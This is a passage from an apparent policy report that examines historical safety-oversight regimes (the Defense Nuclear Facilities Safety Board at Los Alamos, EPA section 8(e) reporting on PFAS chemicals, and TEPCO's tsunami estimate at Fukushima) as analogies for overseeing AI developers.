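| The Secretary sends the Board a plan for carrying out whatever the department accepted | 90 days from publication of the final decision, with a possible 45 more |
| The department completes the plan | One year; the Secretary must explain any longer delay to Congress |

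Even if the Secretary immediately accepts everything, these limits allow about five and a half months between the draft and the plan, and another year for the work. The law provides a faster route for an "imminent or severe threat". The Board sends its recommendation to the President and the Secretary at the same time, and the Secretary advises the President, who decides and promptly tells Congress why. The law sets no deadline for the President's decision.

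The Secretary can refuse on either route. The Secretary can also accept a recommendation and later decide that it costs too much or would interfere with weapons requirements, but must then report that to the President and Congress. A new plant can be built even if the Board objects to its design. The procedure therefore makes the Secretary take public responsibility for a refusal, which matters most when Congress or the public is paying attention. A cabinet member must reply, not the companies that run the sites, and any proposal to give AI institutes a similar procedure would have to address that difference.

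It is hard to say how often the procedure works, because GAO's review gives no totals for the recommendations that the department has accepted, completed or delayed. The review does show that formal recommendations have become rare. The latest, in January 2024, concerned the transport of radioactive material around Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where the safety analysis had left out accidents such as a vehicle crashing off a steep cliff. In fiscal year 2024 the Board also sent the department 20 letters about safety problems. Ten of them required the department to report back, but not to accept or reject anything. The Board used a letter of this kind in its best-documented case, at Los Alamos in 2013.

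### What Los Alamos already knew

The laboratory's Plutonium Facility (PF-4) is the only American site that makes the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads. Too much plutonium in one place can go "critical", starting a chain reaction and giving off a burst of radiation that can kill anyone nearby. To prevent this, specialists work out how much material each job can safely involve, even after a fire or a water leak, and record their reasoning in a criticality safety evaluation.

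By 2013 the laboratory had known for about eight years that its programme fell short. In 2005 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the Energy Department's weapons work, found that the programme did not meet federal rules or industry standards. The laboratory wrote an improvement plan the next year but never completed it. It postponed its promised date for fixing the problems to 2008, then 2010, then 2011, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017).

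The Board had already tried to speed things up, with mixed results. It once concluded that the laboratory needed to more than triple its staff of ten criticality engineers. A written reply can evidently be worthless, since a senior laboratory official wrote back that Los Alamos "does not believe an inadvertent criticality is credible", although such accidents had killed three people there. In 2007, however, after the Board raised concerns about the plutonium vaults, the laboratory found that even the amounts it had authorised could go critical, and it shut PF-4 for a month.

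In August 2011 technicians lined up eight plutonium rods for a photograph, exceeding the posted limit by about 25%. Doug Bowen, who then led the criticality safety staff, said that 12 of its 14 members left within about a year and a half in protest at how managers treated safety. By mid-2013 the laboratory had two full-time and two part-time qualified analysts, with three part-time subcontractors, though by its own estimate it needed 17.

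### What the Board's staff found

The Board's staff inspected PF-4 on 21–23 May 2013, and the Board's chairman later sent their report to the Secretary (Winokur, 2013). The report listed several basic failures. Most written procedures left out the limits meant to prevent a chain reaction, and operators usually worked from posted signs instead. Container labels did not give the mass of the material inside. Of the building's 419 operations with fissile material, 110 had no criticality safety evaluation.

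The staff also read the laboratory's recently updated evaluations for twelve operations. One relied on keeping materials that slow neutrons, and so make a chain reaction easier, out of a storage area. But workers there commonly used polyethylene packaging, which slows neutrons. Several other evaluations did not cover fires or earthquakes. An inspector who only walked round the building could easily have missed these errors, which is a good reason to give an overseer the operator's own analyses.

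Much of the rest was already known. The laboratory and NNSA had both acknowledged that the programme broke the rules, and a group of Energy Department experts had pointed out the poor signs in 2012. The laboratory recorded 15 breaches of its criticality rules in the first half of 2013. Its own employees found nine, NNSA's local office five, and the Board's staff one.

During the May visit, the Board's staff noticed a container of fissile material in part of a glovebox (a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves) where the rules allowed none, and the laboratory evacuated the room. At a meeting the next day, several workers and production managers argued that the container's placement was not a breach, but senior managers ruled that it was and paused work in that room.

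### Who decided to stop work

On 27 June the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused programme work throughout PF-4. The Board's findings had reached him partly through the department. The Board's site representatives recorded in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 21, 2013* (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013) that NNSA's local office had asked the laboratory to respond to the issues the Board's staff had raised in May, a March assessment by the department's experts, and the laboratory's own continuing reviews. Their next report, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 28, 2013* (Davis and Verhaagen, 2013), attributed the pause to reviews of procedures and criticality safety and to recent assessments, without singling out the Board.

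Neile Miller, then acting head of NNSA, recalled the shutdown in the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017). Four federal safety experts had come to warn her that Los Alamos lacked people who could keep plutonium from going critical. With two of them still in her office, she phoned McMillan and recommended an immediate shutdown. He was "reluctant", she said, because he had thought the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept working. He agreed during the call and closed the facility within a day.

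Miller was describing her own role four years later, and McMillan declined to be interviewed. But NNSA's safety chief at the time, Don Nichols, also said that McMillan had not understood how serious the problem was until NNSA "helped him take notice". Held (2013), who succeeded Miller as acting head, gave the official version in a letter that attributes the pause to "shared laboratory and federal concerns". Miller only made a recommendation, but she was then head of the agency that oversaw and paid for the laboratory's weapons work.

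A trade-press account republished by the Los Alamos Study Group, a local disarmament organisation, gives the Board more credit. In that account, McMillan expanded the pause that had begun in the room with the misplaced container. The Board's staff certainly added to the evidence, but the call from Washington was probably decisive. The Board had made no formal recommendation, and its chairman did not write to the Secretary until 15 July, 18 days after work had stopped.

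### What the reply changed

Winokur's letter used the Board's power to require a report. It gave NNSA 30 days to explain how it would correct the failures and what had caused them. Held answered on 15 August with seven things that the laboratory would do before restarting any operation:

1. put the important criticality limits into the written procedures;
2. consider which procedures workers must have in front of them every time;
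3. check that the procedures work as written;
4. make the safety documents available to operators;
5. correct the posted signs;
6. label containers properly;
7. retrain the people who handle the material.

All seven commitments correspond to a problem or suggestion in the Board staff's report. That December, NNSA (2013) told the Board that the laboratory had built its restart process around them, so each activity had to meet them before resuming. The laboratory might have done much of this anyway, since it was already reviewing its procedures in June. But the Board now had a written list to check every restart against. The duty to reply had little to do with stopping work at PF-4, but it probably affected the conditions for restarting it.

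The Board kept pressing NNSA, and in May 2014 Winokur warned the agency that the laboratory was trying to restart high-risk operations without first setting written safety benchmarks. NNSA's new head, Frank Klotz, took the warning to Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, and the two flew to Los Alamos to see McMillan. Moniz said that "actions were taken" but gave no details.

McMillan had expected the pause to last less than a year, but hazardous work began to resume only in 2016, after the country had missed 29 planned tests of existing warhead cores. The laboratory estimated that the idle facility cost up to $1.36 million a day in lost productivity. A 2016 department review, reported in another article republished by the Los Alamos Study Group, found that procedures, signs, labels and training had improved significantly. But the laboratory was still short of staff. In February 2017 the Board reported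 that Los Alamos needed 27 fully qualified criticality engineers and had ten. New engineers take about 18 months to qualify, so the shortage would take longer to fix than the procedures had.

NNSA promised in its December 2013 report to investigate why inadequate performance "persisted for so long before NNSA and [the laboratory] took definitive action." NNSA had known about the problem since 2005 and, as the department's own agency, could have acted at any time.

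### Order 140.1

In May 2018 the department restricted the Board's access through an internal directive, Order 140.1. It replaced a 2001 manual that the department had written with the Board's input. The main changes, which the department's own presentation and the Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA publishes letter to DOE regarding new policy on DNFSB* (2018) describe, were these:

- The Order covered only facilities in the two higher hazard categories.
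- "Public health and safety" now meant the safety of people outside the site boundary, which left out the workers.
- Contractors were to answer the Board only when a department official formally told them to.
- The Secretary could refuse requests that had no reasonable relationship to the Board's mission.

In that presentation, the Department of Energy argued that the Board's legal job was to protect the public, and that facilities in the third hazard category fell outside that job because an accident at one would have only local effects. This argument works only if the public excludes plant workers, who were the people most at risk from a chain reaction at PF-4.

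Board staff estimated in slides (DNFSB, 2018) that the Order could limit the Board's oversight to 29% of the department's defence nuclear facilities. The Board would have had no role at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground waste store in New Mexico. An accident there in 2014, caused by a badly packed drum of waste from Los Alamos, closed the store for more than two years and cost over a billion dollars. The estimate came from the organisation that stood to lose access, and it describes what the Order could have allowed, not what the department withheld.

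The Board could not overrule the Order, so it went to Congress. It held a public hearing on 28 August, and its acting chairman sent the Secretary a list of objections, copied to the leaders of the congressional committees (Hamilton, 2018). The Board told the House Armed Services Committee that its members unanimously believed the department was wrong to use the Order to try to reduce the authority Congress had given them (DNFSB, 2018). The Energy Communities Alliance, which represents local governments near the sites, asked the department to pause the Order until others could comment.

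Congress sided with the Board in a defence act of December 2019. The statute now guarantees the Board access to facilities in every hazard category, and the Board's mission expressly includes the safety of employees and contractors. The Secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. Twice a year, the Board and the Secretary must each tell Congress about any written requests that the department has refused.

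The dispute continued after the new law passed. The department revised its Order, but GAO found in October 2020 that the original had restricted information essential to the Board's work and that the revision had not resolved the concerns, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020). The department and the Board later signed a memorandum on access and communication.

Another objection to the Board is that it adds expense and duplicates other oversight, and the events at Los Alamos partly support this. NNSA's local office found five breaches to the Board's one, and the department's own experts had reported the shortage of engineers a year before the Board's visit. Answering another overseer also takes up scarce specialists' time. But the department's reviewers reported to officials who had production targets to meet, and those officials let the problem continue for eight years. GAO suggests that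 Congress placed the Board outside the department because internal overseers might trade safety against other goals. The statute also limits the expense by requiring the Board to consider whether its recommendations are technically and economically feasible.

### A board without enough members

The Board needs three members for a quorum and has not had all five since 2017. It first lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024. The statute lets the chair keep acting for up to a year without a quorum, as long as another member agrees to any recommendation. The January 2024 recommendation came during that first gap.

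DNFSB (2025) announced that it had lost its quorum again on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, finished his second term in October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. The power to make recommendations may have lapsed then, because Lee had no colleague who could agree to one. Otherwise, it lapsed when the one-year period ended at the end of January 2026, unless new members had joined by then. DNFSB's *Press Releases* listed none as of 30 April.

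GAO had warned that after a year without a quorum the Board could essentially offer only "non-binding advice". The Secretary never had to follow the Board's recommendations but did have to answer them, and the Board lost its right to that answer. The staff can still inspect sites and publish what they see. Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that the Board was still evaluating PF-4 and had sent the department a report on it that October. Department officials told GAO that the number of members made no difference to their daily dealings with the Board, but one member feared that the department would take its letters less seriously.

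The statute requires the President to nominate a replacement within 180 days of the end of a member's term or explain the delay to a Senate committee, but it sets no penalty for prolonging the delay with further explanations. The President also chooses the Secretary of Energy, who must answer the Board's recommendations, so an administration that finds them inconvenient can escape that duty by leaving the Board's seats empty.

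## Fluorinated chemicals and the studies companies sent to the EPA

Since 1976, chemical companies in the United States have had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) any evidence they obtain that a chemical poses a substantial risk. This rule does not require the agency to reply, whereas the Secretary of Energy has to answer the safety board's recommendations.

Of the older cases, this one is most like an AI developer sharing its own test results, because the companies ran the studies themselves. Two of them, 3M and DuPont, behaved very differently under the same rule. 3M made PFOS, the basis of its Scotchgard stain repellents, and DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon. Both chemicals are PFAS, a family of fluorinated chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly break down in nature.

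### What section 8(e) requires

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act covers any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If the company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, it must immediately inform the EPA. Guidance from EPA (2003) sets the limit at 30 days. The 30 days start when any employee able to appreciate the information's significance obtains it, so a company cannot gain time by keeping the information from its executives.

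The duty covers only what a company knows or could reasonably be expected to know. The EPA explains in its answers to common questions that section 8(e) does not require anyone to search for risks, though deliberately avoiding the information is no excuse. The original Act also made it hard for the agency to order missing tests. For a chemical already on the market, the agency first had to show that it might present an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment were substantially exposed to it, as Higgins explained in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS* (2003). The agency often needed data to show either.

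### Why the EPA could seldom ban a chemical

Section 6 of the Act let the EPA ban a chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk", but the agency had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The EPA began work on asbestos, which causes lung cancer, in 1979. It reviewed more than 100 studies and in 1989 used this power to order a staged ban on most asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and cost about $450–800 million.

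The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges objected that the agency had compared only two options, a ban and no further rules under the Act. They wanted it to start with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and work upwards, calculating the costs and benefits of each step. They also faulted the agency for refusing to weigh the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos, some of them known carcinogens.

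Some of this criticism was fair. The agency itself estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128–227 million. It defended that cost by pointing to lives the ban would save after 2000, which it had not tried to count.

But few rules could have met the court's standard. Higgins notes that the EPA had spent nearly ten years and compiled a 45,000-page record on asbestos, whose dangers were unusually well documented. According to Rothschild (2024), the agency did not attempt another ban after the ruling, and people long thought the Act had no practical force. The EPA had the legal power to suspend chemicals already on sale, but little hope of using it. Its position was much stronger with new chemicals, because companies had to notify it before making them.

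### How 3M came to give up PFOS

3M learned in 1997 that the American blood supply contained traces of PFOS, according to Minnesota Public Radio (2005). It told the EPA on 15 May 1998 that almost everyone had the chemical in their blood, plaintiffs suing the company say in *Motion to Compel* (2022). Higgins reports that neither 3M nor the agency thought the finding serious enough to trigger section 8(e), because the amounts were tiny.

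3M then ran toxicity tests and paid for university research, with the agency's encouragement. Researchers found PFOS in fish, birds and marine mammals around the world. In a two-generation study of rats, higher doses killed all the first-generation offspring, and a lower dose killed many in the second generation.

3M's representatives arranged to meet EPA officials on 28 April 2000, as the company's lawyers confirmed in Latham & Watkins' *Meeting with 3M April 28, 2000* (2000). According to the plaintiffs' filing, 3M handed over 149 internal studies on 4 May, some dating from 1975. On 16 May the company announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals.

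In a press release, EPA (2000) quoted its head, Carol Browner, giving 3M "great credit" for coming forward voluntarily. The same day, Charles Auer, director of the agency's chemical control division, sent a blunter email to officials in other governments and forwarded it to 3M. In the email, *Phaseout of PFOS* (Auer, 2000), he called the continued manufacture and use of PFOS "an unacceptable technology that should be eliminated". He also conceded that the agency's risk assessment rested on many assumptions and that the agency had not yet reviewed a large body of data from 3M. He wrote that regulation "would have been difficult and time consuming at best". Two days later, the agency told the New York Times that it had pressed 3M to find a solution, as Barboza reported in *EPA says it pressured 3M over Scotchgard chemical* (2000).

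The threat of a ban probably had little to do with 3M's decision, since the company, like Auer, could see that the asbestos ruling made bans hard to impose. The risk of lawsuits is a likelier reason. A plaintiff only has to show that a product more likely than not caused an injury, which is much easier than meeting the standard the court had set for the EPA. A chemical that never breaks down could also expose its maker to claims for decades. A 3M representative told Higgins that the company was not really concerned about liability. Some observers thought investors were concerned about it, because 3M's share price rose about 5% after the announcement.

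Publicity also mattered, because the EPA could describe PFOS as persistent, accumulating and toxic, much as officials described DDT, without banning anything. The exit was also fairly cheap for 3M. The affected products brought in about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, according to 3M (2000), and 3M and other manufacturers introduced many alternatives within months. 3M was the only American producer of PFOS, so no domestic rival could simply take over its customers.

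Later evidence makes it hard to accept Higgins's conclusion that 3M mainly wanted to do the right thing. People he interviewed at the company, at the EPA and in the environmental movement all said it did, and 3M seemed to have approached the agency before the law required it. But the EPA fined 3M $1.5 million for failing to report studies, according to FOX 9's *3M watchdog says he 'agonized' over PFAS chemicals in video deposition*. Several of the violations concerned PFOS and PFOA, the agency said in a statement republished by Nexreg. Rich Purdy, a 3M scientist, had resigned in February 2000 partly because the company had not reported all its findings.

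3M still gave up a profitable product line while the risk was uncertain. The most plausible explanation is that it expected the evidence to get worse and that its talks with the EPA brought the decision forward. Its exit also allowed the EPA, which had been unable to ban these chemicals, to treat a return to them as a "significant new use", which a company must submit for review before starting. The EPA issued two such rules in 2002.

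### What DuPont kept back

3M stopped making PFOA as well, but DuPont went on using it. The EPA's memorandum on the case it later brought against DuPont (EPA, 2013) describes what the company had not reported. In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and found that PFOA had passed to their unborn children. By 1987 it understood that tap water near its West Virginia plant contained more PFOA than its own guideline of one part per billion. In 1997 the agency asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" on PFOA, and the company left the 1981 results out of its reply.

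The agency learned of these findings in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company over contaminated drinking water. In 2004 he sent the agency blood test results from twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with an average of about 5 in the general population.

The EPA filed two complaints against DuPont in 2004 and eventually alleged eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e). The 1981 results were the most serious. Under the agency's penalty policy, every day of silence could count, but DuPont had several ways to reduce the bill:

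| Possible ruling on the 1981 results | Maximum penalty for that violation |
|---|---|
| Every day from June 1981 to March 2001 counts in full | $183.8 million |
| Only days within five years of the complaint count | $16.6 million |
| DuPont's silence did not directly disrupt the agency's work | $6.1 million |
| The EPA brought the case too late | Nothing |

DuPont was prepared to argue that the results merely confirmed animal data it had already submitted. The EPA had also weakened its case on the drinking water in the 1990s, when it offered companies reduced consequences if they audited their files for unreported studies. The terms were so confusing that the judge could not tell whether the agency had waived this violation.

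DuPont and the EPA settled in December 2005. According to the EPA, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. BuildingGreen's *DuPont Fined by EPA* reports that $5 million of the project money went to research on whether nine DuPont products break down into PFOA, and the rest to chemistry teaching in local schools. The EPA called the penalty its largest ever of this kind, but the maximum had been about $300 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

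DuPont had settled Bilott's lawsuit that February for $107.6 million, more than ten times the EPA's later penalty, according to WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical*. The lawsuit had also supplied the evidence for the agency's first charges.

In 2006 DuPont, 3M and other companies agreed with the EPA to phase out PFOA voluntarily. They aimed to end its use by 2015, according to Wisconsin Watch (2022), 15 years after 3M had stopped making it. The lawsuit and the penalty case probably made DuPont more willing to sign.

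The public health results were mixed because DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, another PFAS. This time the company sent the EPA its findings, in 16 reports between 2006 and 2013. They showed that GenX caused many of the same problems in laboratory animals as PFOA, including cancer. The reports were in a public database, but the agency appeared to be unaware of them when journalists wrote about them in 2016, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). In October 2021, the EPA finally based its toxicity assessments of GenX largely on DuPont's reports. By then the chemical had entered the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

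### The reports nobody published

The agency's lapse in handling the GenX reports was one of many. In 2019 The Intercept searched the same database and found reports on 40 other new PFAS compounds, describing effects in animals such as convulsions and cancers. All 40 went on the market, and all were still unregulated in November 2021.

Until 2019, outsiders could at least look for such reports online, where the EPA posted 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018. Between January 2019 and November 2021, the agency received at least 1,240 reports but posted only one.

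EPA (2022) explained that the postings stopped because the one employee who did them by hand retired in December 2018, and other staff who might have taken over were busy publishing information about new chemicals. An environmental lawyer quoted by The Intercept suspected that chemical companies had lobbied for the change, but the article gives no direct evidence. The statute doesn't require the agency to publish the reports, so the halt did not break the law. Anyone who knew to ask could still request copies from the agency's document centre.

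Two EPA scientists, speaking anonymously, told The Intercept that their colleagues were not reading the reports either. The reports went into an internal database that was hard to search, and one scientist called it a "black hole". The agency denied this and said staff promptly reviewed every report.

The EPA's later statements support the scientists. In October 2025, the agency announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 unreviewed reports (EPA, 2025). Staff marked 920 of them, almost a third, as high interest and sent those to other parts of the agency. The agency blamed the previous four years for the backlog, and the Trump administration had a motive to make its predecessor look negligent, but publication had first lapsed in 2019, under Trump. The agency has since automated the publication of non-confidential reports and now alerts roughly 65 staff contacts to relevant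 ones. It did not say in either announcement how many reports had led to a restriction.

A low number would not necessarily show neglect. Reports range from full laboratory studies to short memos, and some concern substances that no company sells yet. Companies also have a reason to send in doubtful findings, because they risk a penalty if they don't. But this makes it more important to sort the reports when they arrive.

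In January 2022 Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents government whistleblowers, sued the EPA for the missing reports under freedom of information law. PEER's *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety Warnings* (2022) recounts that the agency resumed posting within weeks. The EPA had promised in 2021 to address the problem, so the lawsuit may have mainly affected when it acted.

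### What the 2016 reform changed

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement that had defeated the asbestos ban. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering the cost of restricting it. Congress made the same change for imminent hazards, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. The reform also required the agency to evaluate chemicals already on the market and made it easier to order tests. The agency uses Section 8(e) reports to help decide which tests to order.

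Courts have not yet settled how far the new powers go. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that by mid-2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the 1989 ban, had not ruled in new cases on asbestos and the solvent methylene chloride. The Ninth Circuit sent back a rule on a flame retardant because the agency did not have enough evidence to justify leaving some routes of exposure unregulated.

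The EPA's backlog of unread reports grew even after the reform gave the agency stronger powers. An EPA spokesperson told The Intercept that the agency had never received the money it needed for its new duties.

### How others used the record

A filed report could still be useful when the EPA could not ban the chemical or failed to read the report. Agency staff use reports on one chemical to judge new ones with a similar structure, for which they may have no test data. They can then act before any business depends on the new chemical. According to the EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, the agency also routinely sends the data to other federal agencies.

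Outsiders also used the files. 3M had contributed nearly 1,200 documents to a public EPA docket, and almost nobody outside the company and the agency had read them. The San Diego Earth Times' *The Scotchgard Papers* drew on them to dispute 3M's claim that its exit was a responsible response to new data.

Lawsuits made many more documents public. Minnesota sued 3M over contaminated waste in an $850 million case, and the state's attorney general and a judge unsealed tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. A lawyer in Detroit then used documents from that case to sue 3M for residents of a Michigan city. 3M has said it spent more than $1.2 billion treating PFAS pollution, according to the Star Tribune's *3M's support for PFAS could cost taxpayers billions of dollars*. These costs are much larger than any penalty the EPA obtained from 3M or DuPont and give other companies a stronger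 reason to stop selling a chemical once they know it is dangerous.

Lawyers forced companies to hand over most of the damaging documents, which section 8(e) had failed to bring to the EPA in time. But because the section made withholding them an offence, the EPA could pursue DuPont when Bilott's documents arrived, without first proving that PFOA was dangerous enough to ban. A company that does report creates dated proof of what it knew, which a plaintiff can later use against it. This gives a cautious company a reason to fix the problem before or soon after it files, but it also gives a less scrupulous company a reason to avoid doing the study.

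The record is useful only if people can read it and tell what it refers to. For decades, companies routinely claimed the chemical's name as confidential, so the public could read a warning but not connect it to a product. In 2010 the EPA began reviewing those claims and, over the industry's objections, publishing the names when it found no good reason for secrecy. By contrast, the public cannot see any of the summaries that AI developers file in California.

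## Fukushima and the tsunami estimate shown to the regulator

In 2008, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, well above the ground on which four of the reactors stood. TEPCO kept this estimate from the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), for almost three years, reportedly sharing it on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out the emergency power needed to cool the reactors. Fuel melted in three of them, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

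### Where the estimate came from

The estimate started from a public forecast issued in July 2002 by a government committee of earthquake experts. The committee concluded that an earthquake like the one that struck off north-eastern Japan in 1896 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. It put the chance of one somewhere in that zone within 30 years at about 20%, according to the facts set out in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022).

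In 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that wrote safety guidelines, said plants should withstand even extremely rare tsunamis. NISA then told operators to check their existing plants against the new guideline, an exercise called the "backcheck". For the backcheck, a TEPCO affiliate modelled the 1896 earthquake as if it had happened off Fukushima, and varied the earthquake's details within reasonable limits. Around April 2008 it reported that the highest modelled wave was 15.707 metres, on the south-east side of the site.

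TEPCO had already raised its tsunami assumptions once since building the plant, as the government inquiry recorded in its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, 2011).

| Basis for the figure | Height above sea level |
|---|---|
| Original permits, 1966–72: highest wave seen at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
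| Civil engineers' method of 2002, based on recorded tsunamis | 5.7 m, later 6.1 m |
| TEPCO's calculation from research on the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 | More than 9 m |
| TEPCO's calculation from the 2002 earthquake forecast | 15.7 m |
| For comparison: ground level at reactors 1 to 4 | 10 m |

### Why TEPCO asked for more research

TEPCO studied possible defences against the larger wave, then stopped and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the forecast. TEPCO regarded the 15.7-metre figure as hypothetical because the calculation moved an earthquake from one stretch of coast to another. It distrusted the Jogan figure because researchers had not yet settled where and how that earthquake occurred.

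There was some scientific basis for these doubts. Experts disagreed about whether this kind of earthquake could happen off Fukushima, and in 2003 the government committee rated its confidence in the location and the odds as "slightly low". More research was a reasonable response, but running the reactors unprotected in the meantime was much less reasonable. The Investigation Committee thought TEPCO should have acted despite the uncertainty, because historical records cover few tsunamis and a single wave can disable many safety systems at once.

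The choice of reviewer also favoured TEPCO. The society's tsunami panel included researchers from TEPCO and other power companies, and the panel's 2002 method assumed no source of tsunamis off Fukushima. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the companies' involvement improper and criticised NISA for adopting the method without checking it. It also found that, when assessing tsunami risk, TEPCO considered whether it might have to shut reactors or be more likely to lose lawsuits, but ignored the danger to the public.

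### What NISA knew before 7 March 2011

NISA did not need TEPCO's estimate to know that the plant was vulnerable. It had several earlier opportunities to act:

- **August 2002.** NISA asked TEPCO about the new forecast. TEPCO consulted one member of the expert panel, who had objected to the panel's conclusion, and said it would treat the question as one of probabilities. NISA accepted this.
- **From 2006.** NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. They also knew that a wave higher than the civil engineers' estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores.
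- **June and July 2009.** A working group reviewing TEPCO's interim backcheck report raised the Jogan earthquake, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. NISA left the matter to further research.
- **August and September 2009.** TEPCO explained the Jogan tsunami to NISA and gave it trial calculations of wave heights. NISA did not ask for any construction work.

The backcheck should have brought the 15.7-metre estimate to NISA much sooner. TEPCO had put off its tsunami assessment to the final report, due in June 2009, but then decided on its own to move the deadline to January 2016. NISA did not hold TEPCO to the original date.

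Asia & Japan Watch's *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11* reports that a NISA official told journalists in August 2011 about a written communication from TEPCO, dated 7 March, which said a tsunami could exceed 10 metres. NISA took no immediate action. Four days was far too short to build a seawall. The minister might conceivably have had the reactors shut down by 11 March, but their fuel would still have produced heat and needed power for cooling. An AI institute that first sees a model after launch is similarly too late to advise on whether to release it.

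### What NISA could order

NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The minister held the main legal power, under Article 40 of the Electricity Business Act. If a plant did not meet the ministry's technical standards, the minister could order the operator to repair, alter or relocate equipment, or to stop using it. Anyone who disobeyed risked up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 3 million yen. The law therefore allowed suspension, but officials and judges disagreed about whether that power covered the tsunami danger.

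| Possible step | Legal position before the accident |
|---|---|
| Order changes or a shutdown where a plant broke the technical standards | Clearly allowed |
| Use that power when new science cast doubt on a plant's basic design | Disputed |
| Make operators finish the backcheck on time | A request without legal force |
| Require measures against severe accidents | No binding rules; left to operators |

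The state argued in court that Article 40 did not apply to a plant's basic design. On this reading, officials examined the basic design once, when they granted the permit, and could use Article 40 only for later, more detailed matters. If new research then showed that the site was too low, NISA could ask the operator to respond but, short of withdrawing the permit, could not force it to.

Justice Mamoru Miura, who dissented in the Supreme Court case, thought the state had misread its own law. The technical standards explicitly covered tsunamis and required operators to take "appropriate measures" if one was likely to damage a reactor. Knowledge of tsunamis was bound to improve during a plant's life, so he found it implausible that the law would allow the minister only to make requests. In 2020 the Sendai High Court had also ruled that the minister should have used Article 40 by the end of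 2006 at the latest.

Miura's reading fits the wording better. A law that lets a minister suspend a plant over tsunami danger would be of little use if it covered only the risks known when the plant was built. But the law was unclear enough that officials thought they lacked this power. Miura concluded that, in practice, no organisation had been responsible for using it.

There was less dispute about severe accidents, which go beyond what a plant's design allows for. From the early 1990s the authorities left preparations to the operators, who covered equipment failures and human error but not earthquakes or tsunamis. When regulators moved towards binding rules in 2010, the power companies' federation lobbied to slow the process. The National Diet's commission also found that NISA had told operators they did not have to plan for a total loss of power, and had then asked them to write the justification.

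Unclear law was therefore only part of the problem. The commission concluded that the industry had captured its regulator, and that both wanted to avoid lawsuits and shutdowns. Both had also long assured the public that the plants were safe. The Investigation Committee pointed out that these assurances made improvements awkward, because people could take any new defence as an admission that the old ones were inadequate.

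### Would an order have prevented the accident?

On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled, by three justices to one, that the state did not have to compensate evacuees in four lawsuits. The majority did not decide whether the minister should have acted. It considered only whether an order would have prevented the accident, and reasoned as follows:

1. Japanese plants protected themselves from tsunamis by keeping the site dry, if necessary with a seawall.
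2. An order would therefore most likely have led TEPCO to build a wall against the wave it had calculated.
3. In that calculation, water came over the south-east side of the site and stood no more than about 2.6 metres deep near the main buildings. The wall would have concentrated on that side.
4. The real tsunami also came over the east side, and the water reached a depth of about 5.5 metres.
5. The wall would probably not have kept the water out, so a similar accident could well have happened anyway.

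In 2008 TEPCO calculated a tsunami height of more than 15 metres, and the real tsunami also exceeded 15 metres. This makes the estimate look more accurate than it was. It was about right on peak height but wrong about how much water would arrive and from where.

Justice Koichi Kusano added that if the earthquake had been the size forecast in 2002, the plant would probably have avoided a similar accident even without an order, because it would likely have kept its outside power supply. He was horrified to find that this depended partly on luck. Reactor 3, for example, happened to be drawing its power through reactor 2 that day.

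Miura disagreed about what an order would have achieved. He thought TEPCO would have needed to allow for errors in its model and protect the east side too. Because a wall would take years to build, TEPCO would also have had to make the rooms holding the emergency power equipment watertight in the meantime. He noted that the buildings kept out some of the water in 2011 even though almost none had such protection. He concluded that the emergency power would probably have survived with proper doors and seals.

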